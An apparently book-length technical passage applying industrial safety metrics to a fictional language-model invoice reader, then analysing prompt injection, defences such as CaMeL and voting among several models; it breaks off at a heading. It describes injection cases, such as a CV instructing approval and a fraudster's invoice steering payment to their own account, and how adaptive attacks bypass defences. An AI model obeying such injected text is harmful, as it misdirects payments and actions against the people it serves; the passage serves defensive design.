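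|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 of 50 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Assertions | 20 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Assertions and order match | 10 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| All three | 6 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

The 17% in the first row is also the assumption coverage of the crash-only fault model, because the safe failure fraction is the probability that a failure is safe or detected. With all three checks, the assumption that the reader fails loudly is right for 90% of its failures.

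The standard counts detected failures as safe only on the assumption that somebody responds to them immediately. If the clerk who reviews the rejected records overlooks one wrong record in five, the company stops about 35 of the 50, or 70%. An audit that finds a wrong payment three weeks later doesn't count as detection.

### What the bands permit

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4. It uses the safe failure fraction to limit which level a design can claim. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give these limits for "type B" components, whose failures engineers don't fully understand:

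| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no dangerous failure | Tolerates one | Tolerates two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Simple, well-understood components (type A) can usually qualify for one level higher. A language model would clearly be type B, so a single invoice reader with all three checks could qualify for at most SIL 2. With one more missed error, the fraction would fall to 53/60, or 88%, and the limit to SIL 1. This is only an illustration, because the standard covers physical harm, not wrong payments.

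To qualify for a level, a design has to stay within the table, have a low enough calculated probability of failure, and meet separate requirements for its software and development process. The table is meant to stop designers from using an optimistic probability to justify too simple a design.

### Why detection rates can't be added or multiplied

The figures 30, 10 and 4 can be added because each counts only the records that the earlier checks let through. The rates that the checks achieve separately can't. Suppose the company runs each check on all 50 wrong records:

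| Check on its own | Wrong records caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 30 | 60% |
| Order match | 38 | 76% |
| Confidence threshold | 30 | 60% |

Adding the catch rates gives 196%, which is impossible. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.40 × 0.24 × 0.40, or 3.8%. At that rate, about 2 of the 50 wrong records would get through, but 6 did.

Multiplying the checks' miss rates works only if a faulty record that passes one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. The order match misses 12 records, all with a wrong bank account or a mishandled deposit, and the assertions miss 10 of those 12. At their average miss rate of 40%, the assertions would miss only about 5.

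To calculate how many records two checks catch together, the company has to know how many both of them catch. Here the overlap is 28, so the assertions and the order match together catch 30 + 38 − 28 = 40. Without the overlap, the company would know only that the total is between 38 and 50. The assertions add only 2 records to what the order match catches alone. An ordinary log doesn't show which records both checks would catch if the program stops at the first rejection, so a test has to run every check on every record.

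Safety engineers have the same problem with redundant hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand note that shared causes often contribute more to the failure of redundant systems than separate failures do. The standard's usual model assumes that a fixed fraction of failures, β, affects all the copies at once. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, few researchers outside the nuclear industry had systematically checked such assumptions against field data. Similarly, if a fraction β of the wrong records gets past every available check, diagnostic coverage can't exceed 1 − β, however many checks the company combines.

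### How false alarms improve the safe failure fraction

The confidence threshold sends 50 records to a person, and 46 of them are correct. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces the standard's definition of a safe failure, which includes a safety function operating when it isn't needed. Under that definition, the 46 false alarms are safe failures, and the safe failure fraction becomes (54 + 46) / (60 + 46) = 100/106, or 94%. The assertions and the order match reject about 47 more correct records, and counting those would raise the fraction to 96%, although the company still makes the same 6 wrong payments.

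An engineer could exploit this by making the checks reject correct records. If they rejected 540, the fraction would be 594/600, or 99%, and the engineer could claim SIL 3 for a single reader. At 90%, SIL 3 requires a design that tolerates a dangerous failure.

Lundteigen and Rausand described the problem in their 2006 paper, using the example of a designer who adds features that fail safely but have no safety purpose. One remedy is to leave out safe failures that don't affect the safety function. This wouldn't help with the invoice reader, because its false alarms do affect that function. They also suggested a replacement, the "diagnostic failure fraction", which divides detected dangerous failures by all failures. For the invoice reader it is 44/60, or 73%, and counting the 46 false alarms lowers it to 44/106, or 42%.

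Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, went further and called the safe failure fraction an unnecessary concept. They accepted that rules on redundancy may be needed to compensate for systematic failures, but argued that this fraction shouldn't determine them. According to exida's *What Architectural Constraints Does My Device Meet, and What Does it Mean?* (2016), the new edition of the standard a year later kept the old rules and added an alternative for cases where there is "90% confidence" in a component's failure data.

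False alarms don't change diagnostic coverage, but it can mislead too. Suppose a better model makes none of the 38 errors that the order match catches but still makes the other 12. The checks catch 6 of those 12, so diagnostic coverage drops from 88% to 50%, even though there are still 6 wrong payments. A company choosing between models should compare silent failures per 1,000 invoices and the false alarm rate. Diagnostic coverage is more useful for comparing sets of checks on the same errors.

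### Random and systematic failures

The main objection to borrowing these measures is that engineers designed them for hardware that fails at random. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) describes the usual model, in which a component's failure rate stays constant throughout its useful life, and calls this a useful approximation. If the rate of each type of failure stays constant, the share of failures that the tests detected last year is a reasonable forecast for next year.

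A model's misreadings, such as reading 1.250 as 1.25, are systematic failures. The standard defines these as failures with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change to the design, procedures or similar factors can remove. Random token sampling can make such a misreading intermittent, but its probability still depends on the page.

Diagnostic coverage is therefore an average over different types of error, and it changes when the mix of invoices changes. Suppose the company takes on many suppliers that ask for deposits, and bank-account and deposit errors rise from 12 to 36. The checks still catch all of the other 38 errors and half of these 36, or 56 of 74. Coverage falls from 88% to 76% and silent failures triple to 18, with no change to the model or the checks. Someone who writes invoices to evade the checks could reduce coverage much further.

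IEC 61508 handles systematic failures mainly through requirements on how people design, install and use a system. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) give the omission of these failures from the calculations as one reason to doubt the results, even for industrial equipment. The 88% describes how the company's checks performed on one set of invoices with one version of the model. The company would need to measure again for a new model version or a new group of suppliers.

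### What the standards for AI advise

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is the international guidance on AI in safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known method would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

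Its advice is mostly about the system around the model. Designers can add a simpler backup without AI, or a supervising function that keeps the model's outputs within safe limits. If the limits are too tight, they alone determine the output and the model serves no purpose, as with an invoice reader that may pay only the exact amount on the order.

If the monitor also uses AI, designers have to justify how independent it is of the model it monitors. Using different training data, labelling rules or development teams can help.

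TR 5469 also recommends deriving the size of the test set from the target failure rate and the required confidence. It warns that this gives no hard upper limit on the error rate. Testing can give a statistical confidence interval, but only for inputs similar enough to the test data. TR 5469 discusses the share of failures that are safe in relation to random hardware faults, which testers can imitate by changing a neural network's weights.

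For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), lists "output insufficiencies" of AI separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. Listing them separately would make it harder to present a figure for hardware errors as evidence about a model's answers. The document is still in force, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification with requirements, guidance and examples, succeeds TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged. The examples were still a committee draft in spring 2026, and comments closed on 11 April, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

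### How many errors a claim requires

The number of errors in the test limits how precisely the company can know its diagnostic coverage. For a detection rate p measured on n errors, a common 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the checks catch 44 of 50 errors, the interval for the share caught runs from 76% to 94%. With 50 wrong records per 1,000 invoices, the company should expect 3 to 12 silent failures. Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many errors. The safe failure fraction of 54/60 has an interval of 80% to 95%, which is too wide to determine which band the invoice reader belongs in.

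High coverage is especially expensive to demonstrate. If the true coverage were 99%, the checks would catch 299 errors in a row with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A run of 299 errors without a miss is therefore enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that coverage is above 99%. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

| Coverage to demonstrate | Errors needed if none is missed | Errors needed if one is missed | Invoices to check by hand if none is missed |
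|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 120 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |

(The last column assumes that 5% of invoices produce a wrong record.)

These numbers are valid only if the errors are independent and weren't used to write the checks. If 200 of the 299 errors come from misreading one supplier's layout, they mostly show that the checks can catch that misreading, and the company has much less evidence than it appears to from the table. If an engineer wrote the assertions after studying these same 50 wrong records, the checks will probably do worse on the next 50.

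### Failures that nobody has found

Diagnostic coverage is easy to overestimate because the company can count only the failures it knows about. Suppose suppliers complain about 2 of the 6 wrong payments and nobody notices the other 4. The company then knows of 46 wrong records, of which the checks caught 44, so its coverage appears to be 96%. If no supplier complains, it appears to be 100%.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the records that passed. For every 1,000 invoices, about 853 records pass, including the 6 wrong ones. A sample of 300 contains about 2 wrong records on average, but there is a 12% chance that it contains none. A sample with no wrong records suggests, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of accepted records are wrong, which is 8 or 9 of the 853. Coverage is then at least about 84%.

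The clerk who checks the sample can also miss errors. To estimate how many, the company can add known errors to the records without telling the clerk, which software testers call error seeding. Suppose it seeds 20 wrong records among the 853, and the clerk finds 16 of them (80%) along with 5 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as seeded ones, the clerk also finds 80% of the real errors, so there are about 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 of them. Coverage is then 44 / (44 + 6.25), or 88%. The program needs a list of the seeded records so that it never pays them.

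The company can also test the checks with seeded errors, which is much quicker than waiting for 300 real ones. It can seed as many of the rare types as it likes, provided it then weights the results by how often each type really occurs. If the checks catch 50 of 100 seeded bank-account and deposit errors and all 100 seeded errors of other types, the weighted coverage is (12 × 50% + 38 × 100%) / 50, or 88%. A simple average would give 75%.

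Random changes to a record are often too easy to catch, so the seeded errors should copy mistakes the model has made, as should those for testing a judge. These copied mistakes still can't test the confidence threshold, because an altered record keeps the score the model gave the original. The company needs scans that lead the model to make the mistake itself to test the threshold.

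## Allowing for inputs written by an adversary

The invoice reader's fault model excludes invoices written to manipulate the language model, although anyone who knows the company's email address can send one. All the error and detection rates given so far therefore apply only to accidental failures.

*Decentralized Validation for Non-malicious Arbitrary Fault Tolerance in Paxos* (2020), a paper on replicated servers, distinguishes accidental from malicious faults by their probability distributions. Accidental faults follow some distribution, even if it is unknown, while malicious faults don't follow a predefined one and can occur in response to the measures engineers take against them.

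An engineer has to decide for each input, rather than once for the whole model, whether to assume only accidental mistakes or also an adversary who can choose the output. Suppose a model reads invoices from strangers and also summarises the company's own purchase orders. It sometimes makes mistakes on the purchase orders, but a stranger who writes an invoice may be able to choose what the model outputs when it reads it.

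### Prompt injection as a fault

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text that it is processing as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV includes an instruction to approve it.

Engineers can fix a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next one. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that others can trick into using its privileges for them.

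*Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) defines an intrusion as a fault with two causes, a vulnerability and an attack that exploits it. Here the vulnerability is that the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, and the attack is the adversary's text. The company can't remove the vulnerability or stop strangers from writing in, so it has to limit the damage.

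### Why the measured rates no longer hold

The invoice reader silently misreads 5% of ordinary invoices (a fictional figure, as before). That rate is an average over the invoices that suppliers happen to send, but an attacker can look for an invoice that the system misreads and send only that one.

The same applies to the checks, which catch 88% of wrong records. Even if each attempt has an independent 88% chance of being caught, enough attempts will get a wrong record through, as with repeated calls to the model. Attackers can do better than this by learning from each rejection and reusing whatever works.

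Tests of defences against prompt injection show how large the difference can be. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two evaluations in which the attackers adapted to the defence. In one, they bypassed each of eight published defences more than half the time. The other reported attack success rates above 90% against twelve defences. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that claims of effectiveness for several defences were based on tests against only a few known attacks.

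A low measured rate of successful attacks can also hide a weakness that an attacker could use every time. In *The Same Zero* (2026), one defence let through only 3 of 576 attacks, or 0.5%, but all three used the same tool. An attacker who knew this would target that tool rather than pick attacks at random. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in one benchmark without any added defence, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues warn in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) against taking this as general robustness, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed.

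If three replicas each misread 5% of ordinary invoices independently, two or more misread the same invoice only 0.7% of the time. But they all read the same document, so an attacker who can mislead one may mislead all three. Using different models may help, but nobody can reliably say how likely that is. Veríssimo and colleagues warn that malicious common-mode faults make it risky to assume a number of "independent" faulty components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the number can grow while the system runs, as compromised agents affect others. Quorum thresholds, which set how many replicas must agree, depend on that number having a limit.

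### An invoice that passes every assertion

Suppose a fraudster writes an invoice for 1,250 euros in the name of Nordwind GmbH but lists their own bank account. The model might read the invoice perfectly, or text in the invoice might make the model write a record that differs from what a person would see on the page. The checks face the same difficulty in both cases.

| Check | Where the compared values come from | Result |
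|---|---|---|
| Line items sum to the total | Both from the fraudster | Passes |
| Supplier is on the register | A name the fraudster copied; the company's register | Passes |
| Due date follows invoice date | Both from the fraudster | Passes |
| Amount matches the order | The fraudster; the company's order | Passes if the fraudster knows of an open order |
| Confidence is above 0.98 | The model's processing of the fraudster's text | Probably passes, if the text is clear |
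| Account is the one on file (new check) | The fraudster; the company's register | Fails |

The existing checks catch 44 of 50 accidental errors and none of the copies of this invoice. More assertions about the record's internal consistency wouldn't help, because the fraudster can satisfy those too. The new check works because it compares the record with a value that the fraudster can't write.

### Tracing where each input comes from

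To find such weaknesses before an attacker does, the engineer can work through the system one input at a time:

1. List everything that enters the model's prompt, including tool results and stored notes, and record who can write to it.
2. Follow each input forward and mark what it can influence, such as a value in the record, the choice of action or a later run.
3. Label every derived value as untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.
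4. For each path from an untrusted input to a harmful action, either accept the adversarial assumption or remove the model's authority.

Accepting the assumption means making the rest of the path safe whatever the model outputs. Removing the model's authority means it no longer supplies the value or takes the action.

The labelling rule comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to secrecy. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

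For the invoice reader, the result could look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What it can influence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Anyone | Every field of the record | Adversarial; the model no longer supplies the bank account |
| Purchase order | Purchasing staff | The expected amount | Accidental errors only |
| Supplier register | Accounts staff, often from suppliers' letters | Where the money goes | The model can't edit it; a person confirms changes with the supplier |
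| Notes from earlier invoices | Whoever wrote those invoices | Later records | Adversarial; delete them or keep the label |

The register is easy to mismanage. If a clerk copies new account numbers from letters without confirming them, the fraudster can use the clerk to change the register, and the new check will pass. The stored notes matter because hostile text can also take effect in a later request (*SPA*, 2026).

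David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger may submit an invoice but not order a payment, so a model reading the stranger's invoice shouldn't be able to order one either.

### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

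| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
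| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Falsify the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

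CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
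3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

For an invoice, the program might be:

```
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", invoice)
order = find_open_order(number)
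pay(account_on_file(order.supplier), order.amount_due)
```

Text in the invoice can change the order number, but it can't add a second payment or supply an account. At worst, a false invoice makes the company pay a real supplier for a real order, possibly before the goods arrive. Checking the delivery note first would prevent that.

The labels are needed because a fixed program doesn't protect the values in it. If the program took the account from the invoice, the fraudster would get the money without changing any step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Their system checks the whole program against such policies before running it, and has the model repair any program that violates one.

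Under strict labelling, even the program above breaks this rule, because the untrusted invoice determines which order the program looks up. The company has to decide explicitly that choosing among open orders with confirmed deliveries is harmless. Security researchers call this decision endorsement.

Untrusted values can also decide which branch of a program runs. If the program skips the delivery check for invoices marked "urgent", a fraudster can mark an invoice urgent to avoid the check. The design prevents attackers from adding new branches, but engineers still have to make sure that every existing branch is safe.

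The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which every agent used CaMeL, and some attacks still succeeded. One agent had included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which treated the whole message as trusted. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate fell to zero when the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels and had the interpreter enforce the separation.

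### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel services, plus attacks hidden in the data. An early assessment in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) was that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". Later tests confirm the security but found a much higher cost:

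- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59.
- In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with its policies enforced cut successful attacks from 28.3% to 0.4%. Under attack, it completed 37.0% of tasks, compared with 72.0% for an undefended agent.
- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on. The paper's own system completed about twice as many, which was roughly level with CaMeL without policies.

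All three papers propose rival systems, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original developers, also found a substantial drop in performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies switched on, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Separating the channels between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for those two.

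Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model writes the program before any data is available. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to the tool descriptions. It also can't change a search based on an earlier result. The policies cause further loss by blocking steps that some tasks require.

Cruder restrictions can reduce task completion even more. In *The Same Zero*, a defence that limits which tools an agent can use stopped every attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but the defended agent completed only 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for the undefended agent.

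### Whether the adversarial assumption is practical

These losses support the objection that treating a model as fully adversarial makes most uses impractical. For example, an assistant that can't act on the contents of an email can't work through a to-do list that a colleague sends. *AgentDyn* (2026) suggests that AgentDojo understates the problem for some defences. With the best of five defences, an agent completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo under attack, but only 53.4% on AgentDyn's more dynamic tasks.

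Kolluri and colleagues reply that most evaluations are unfair because they count a protected agent's blocked actions as failures but let the unprotected agent act freely. In practice, many agents have to ask a person before any consequential action, so the researchers counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without human approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask every time finished 24.3% of the tasks. FIDES, an agent with data labels similar to CaMeL's, finished 50.1% because it needed approval only for actions that broke a policy. A version that also knew the policies while planning finished 59.1%.

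This agent can also ask a person to endorse a document. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if someone mistakenly endorses a hostile email with ten instructions, the agent may carry out all of them. The experiment didn't test this risk, because it counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people approve correctly.

The reply is convincing for systems that would otherwise need constant approval. It doesn't help much when the agent has to follow instructions from strangers without supervision. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

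The invoice reader is an easier case because only some of its paths need the adversarial assumption. A stranger's invoice never has to determine where the money goes, so for known suppliers the system can take the account from the register without losing any function. A person handles new suppliers and changed accounts. The 6 accidental silent failures need separate treatment, since policies on untrusted data aren't designed to catch a model's ordinary mistakes. Paying the account on file would correct the failures involving a wrong bank account, but not those involving a mishandled deposit.

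## Deciding whether Byzantine agreement helps

The company could also have several models check each payment record and pay only if enough of them agree. Distributed systems have long had protocols for reaching agreement when some participants misbehave, and several recent papers apply them to language models. These protocols make the working participants reach the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong.

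### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Suppose four computers keep copies of the company's payment ledger. One of them, the sender, tells the other three whether to pay an invoice or hold it. One of the four may be faulty, and it may do anything, including telling different computers different things. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions for a solution:

- All working receivers make the same decision.
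- If the sender is working, they make the decision that it sent.

Three computers, a sender and two receivers called A and B, can't meet these conditions if messages carry no signatures. If the sender tells A to pay, but B reports that the sender told it to hold, A can't tell whether B is lying or the sender told them different things. If B is lying, the sender is working, so A has to pay. Since A receives the same messages in both cases, it also pays when the sender is faulty. By the same reasoning, B follows the message it received directly and holds. A faulty sender can therefore make A pay and B hold.

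Adding a fourth computer, C, solves the problem. Each receiver passes the sender's message on to the other two receivers, then follows the majority of the three messages it has.

| Faulty computer | A's three messages | B's three messages | C's three messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender, which tells A and B to pay and C to hold | pay, pay, hold | pay, pay, hold | hold, pay, pay | All three pay |
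| C, after the sender tells everyone to pay | pay, pay, anything | pay, pay, anything | (faulty) | A and B pay |

In general, tolerating f faulty participants without signatures requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. With signatures, B can't forge an order from the sender, so three computers are enough if messages arrive within a known time.

The computers in this example only pass on a decision. If the invoice reader misread 1.250 euros as 1.25 before the sender received the record, every working computer enters 1.25 in its ledger, even though the protocol worked correctly.

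Participants can also check a record before accepting it. But the classical protocols assume that every non-faulty participant checks correctly, as He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. That assumption is reasonable when the check is ordinary code, such as testing whether an account has enough money, but a language model can follow the protocol perfectly and still approve a wrong record.

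### Three ways to classify a wrong answer

Researchers disagree about what kind of fault such an approval is, and their choice affects how many models they think a system needs.

*The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, treats model errors as crash faults and uses 2f + 1 voters. Crash-tolerant protocols need that many computers so that a majority is still running after f stop. Model errors shouldn't be classed as crash faults because these protocols accept whatever the running computers send, including mistaken votes.

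2f + 1 models can still be enough because, as Schneider argued for voting, f + 1 right answers outvote f wrong ones. A trusted program must collect the answers, and at most f of the models can be wrong about the same input. The models don't have to agree among themselves, so it doesn't matter whether they could equivocate.

The limit on simultaneous errors is the weak point. If five voters each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, three or more are wrong in about 0.12% of cases. The paper reports that going up to 13 voters when the first five disagree cuts errors to 3.4 per million. But it also gives a formula for voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, where p is the error rate of one voter:

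error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × error rate with independent voters + ρ × p

The paper puts ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, and extra voters don't reduce it. For the formula to guarantee at most 3.4 errors per million with 13 voters, ρ would have to be below about 0.00005.

The extra voters also depend on an error signal, which is disagreement among the first five models. If all five make the same mistake, the system accepts the answer without asking for more votes.

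*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* instead counts honest mistakes as Byzantine faults. This assumption is safe, but it increases the number of participants needed. To tolerate one attacker and four honest mistakes at once, the classical formula requires 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 participants.

He and Yu put honest mistakes in a separate class, "epistemic faults". A voter with an epistemic fault proves its identity, answers on time and sends everyone the same vote, but the vote is wrong, so the fault is a silent semantic failure. The separate class is useful because such a voter can help approve a wrong record but can't cause the equivocation that makes 3f + 1 necessary. Under He and Yu's conditions, 10 voters can be enough for the case that otherwise needs 16.

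### Why votes alone can't show that a record is right

He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a correct result. They do this by comparing two situations that the protocol cannot distinguish.

Suppose a supplier with offices in Dublin and Munich sends an invoice for "1.250 euros", which means 1.25 euros by the Irish convention and 1,250 euros by the German one. Ten models check a record that lists the amount as 1.25 euros, and all ten sign an approval. The protocol receives the same signatures whichever office wrote the invoice, so it must make the same decision in both cases. If it accepts the record, it is wrong whenever the invoice came from Munich. Rejecting every record would avoid this error, but then no supplier would be paid.

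A guarantee therefore needs something besides the votes. He and Yu list four possibilities: a fixed procedure that can decide whether the record is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest voters will approve the same wrong record. The purchase order is independent evidence. Only the limit on wrong approvals lets a company rely on the vote itself.

Such a limit is hard to achieve with copies of one model. Suppose every copy misreads the same 1% of invoices in the same way, and there are enough copies to approve a record on their own. Then at least 1% of invoices lead to a wrong approval, and adding more copies doesn't lower that figure.

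### Choosing the number of approvals

In He and Yu's model, N voters each approve a proposed record, reject it or abstain. The record goes through if at least q of them approve. The number q is the quorum, and it depends on three limits:

- f is the largest number of voters that may behave arbitrarily.
- e is the largest number of honest voters that will approve the same wrong record.
- u is the largest number of honest voters that will fail to approve a correct record, for instance because they reject it, abstain or time out.

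The quorum must meet three conditions.

A wrong record can receive at most f approvals from faulty voters and e from honest ones, so the quorum q must be larger than f + e.

The condition **q > (N + f)/2** prevents two conflicting records for the same invoice from both being accepted. Any two groups of q voters share at least 2q − N members, and the condition makes this number larger than f. At least one shared member is therefore honest, and an honest voter doesn't approve both records.

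**q ≤ N − f − u.** A correct record can count on only this many approvals, because the faulty voters may stay silent.

With ten voters, f = 1 and u = 1, the second condition requires at least 6 approvals and the third allows at most 8. The result then depends on e:

| Honest voters that may approve the same wrong record (e) | Approvals needed to block it | Quorums that work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6, 7 or 8 |
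| 5 | 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | None |

If e is 7, a quorum of 8 lets some wrong records through, and a quorum of 9 may block correct ones.

An eleventh voter would make a quorum of 9 possible only if it doesn't share the mistake. If it does, e rises to 8 and the quorum has to be at least 10, but a correct record is guaranteed only 9 approvals. Each further copy raises both the minimum quorum and the guaranteed approvals by one, so the approvals always fall one short.

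If e and u are both zero, the second and third conditions together require N > 3f, which is the classical minimum of 3f + 1. In He and Yu's model, voters sign their messages, but early message delays have no known limit. A program can't distinguish a faulty voter from a slow one, so it can't wait for more than N − f votes, even with signatures.

### Measuring the limits

The values of e and u above are assumptions, and the company would have to measure its own. He and Yu's method, applied to invoices, works like this:

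1. Collect payment records that are known to be right or wrong, from the kinds of invoices the company handles.
2. Have every model vote on every record.
3. For each wrong record, count the approvals. Choose e so that only a small share of wrong records, such as 5%, get more than e.
4. For each correct record, count the missing approvals and choose u in the same way.
5. Allow for sampling error, then test the chosen quorum on new records.

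Suppose the company tests 500 wrong records, and more than four models approve 10 of them (fictional figures). That is 2%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3.4%. An e of 4 therefore meets a 5% limit but not a 1% limit. Even a good quorum sometimes fails, because more than e models will occasionally approve the same wrong record.

The average error rate of the models can't replace this test. Suppose each of nine honest models approves 20% of wrong records, and a tenth, faulty one approves everything. In one committee the honest models' errors are independent. In the other, one wrong record in ten misleads all of them, and each model independently approves 11% of the rest. The table shows how many wrong records go through:

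| Quorum | Independent errors | One record in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Raising the quorum nearly eliminates wrong approvals in the first committee and does almost nothing in the second.

Real models share many errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different architectures and developers. Buying models from several developers is a reasonable way to try to lower e, but the company still has to check whether it worked.

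Adding models can also mean adding worse ones, so a company considering voting should compare the vote with its best model, not its average one.

The measured limits also go out of date. He and Yu suggest that they should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, prompt or tool changes. Like the other measured rates, the limits don't apply to invoices written by an attacker. He and Yu report no experiments, and their two example committees have made-up error rates. Their inequalities are sound, but they don't show whether a real committee of models has a small enough e.

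### When the models run the agreement themselves

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language models negotiate an agreement on an easy task instead of leaving that to ordinary code. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular one.

In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as a valid consensus only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

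In 600 runs without any faulty agent, only 41.6% reached a valid consensus. The success rate was 15.8% for Qwen3-8B and 67.4% for Qwen3-14B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

The researchers then added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones. The disruptive agents could propose any number but couldn't send different messages to different agents, so they were weaker than classical Byzantine agents. Even one disruptive agent greatly reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, which a calling program can at least detect, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result.

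These are two small models from one family, and stronger models might do much better. But when no agents are faulty, a few lines of ordinary code solve the problem in a single round by having each agent send its number to all the others and adopt the smallest. Even if newer models could do this every time, there would be little reason to have them run the protocol, since ordinary code can run it using values or votes that the models supply.

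### The claim of tolerating 85.7% faulty agents

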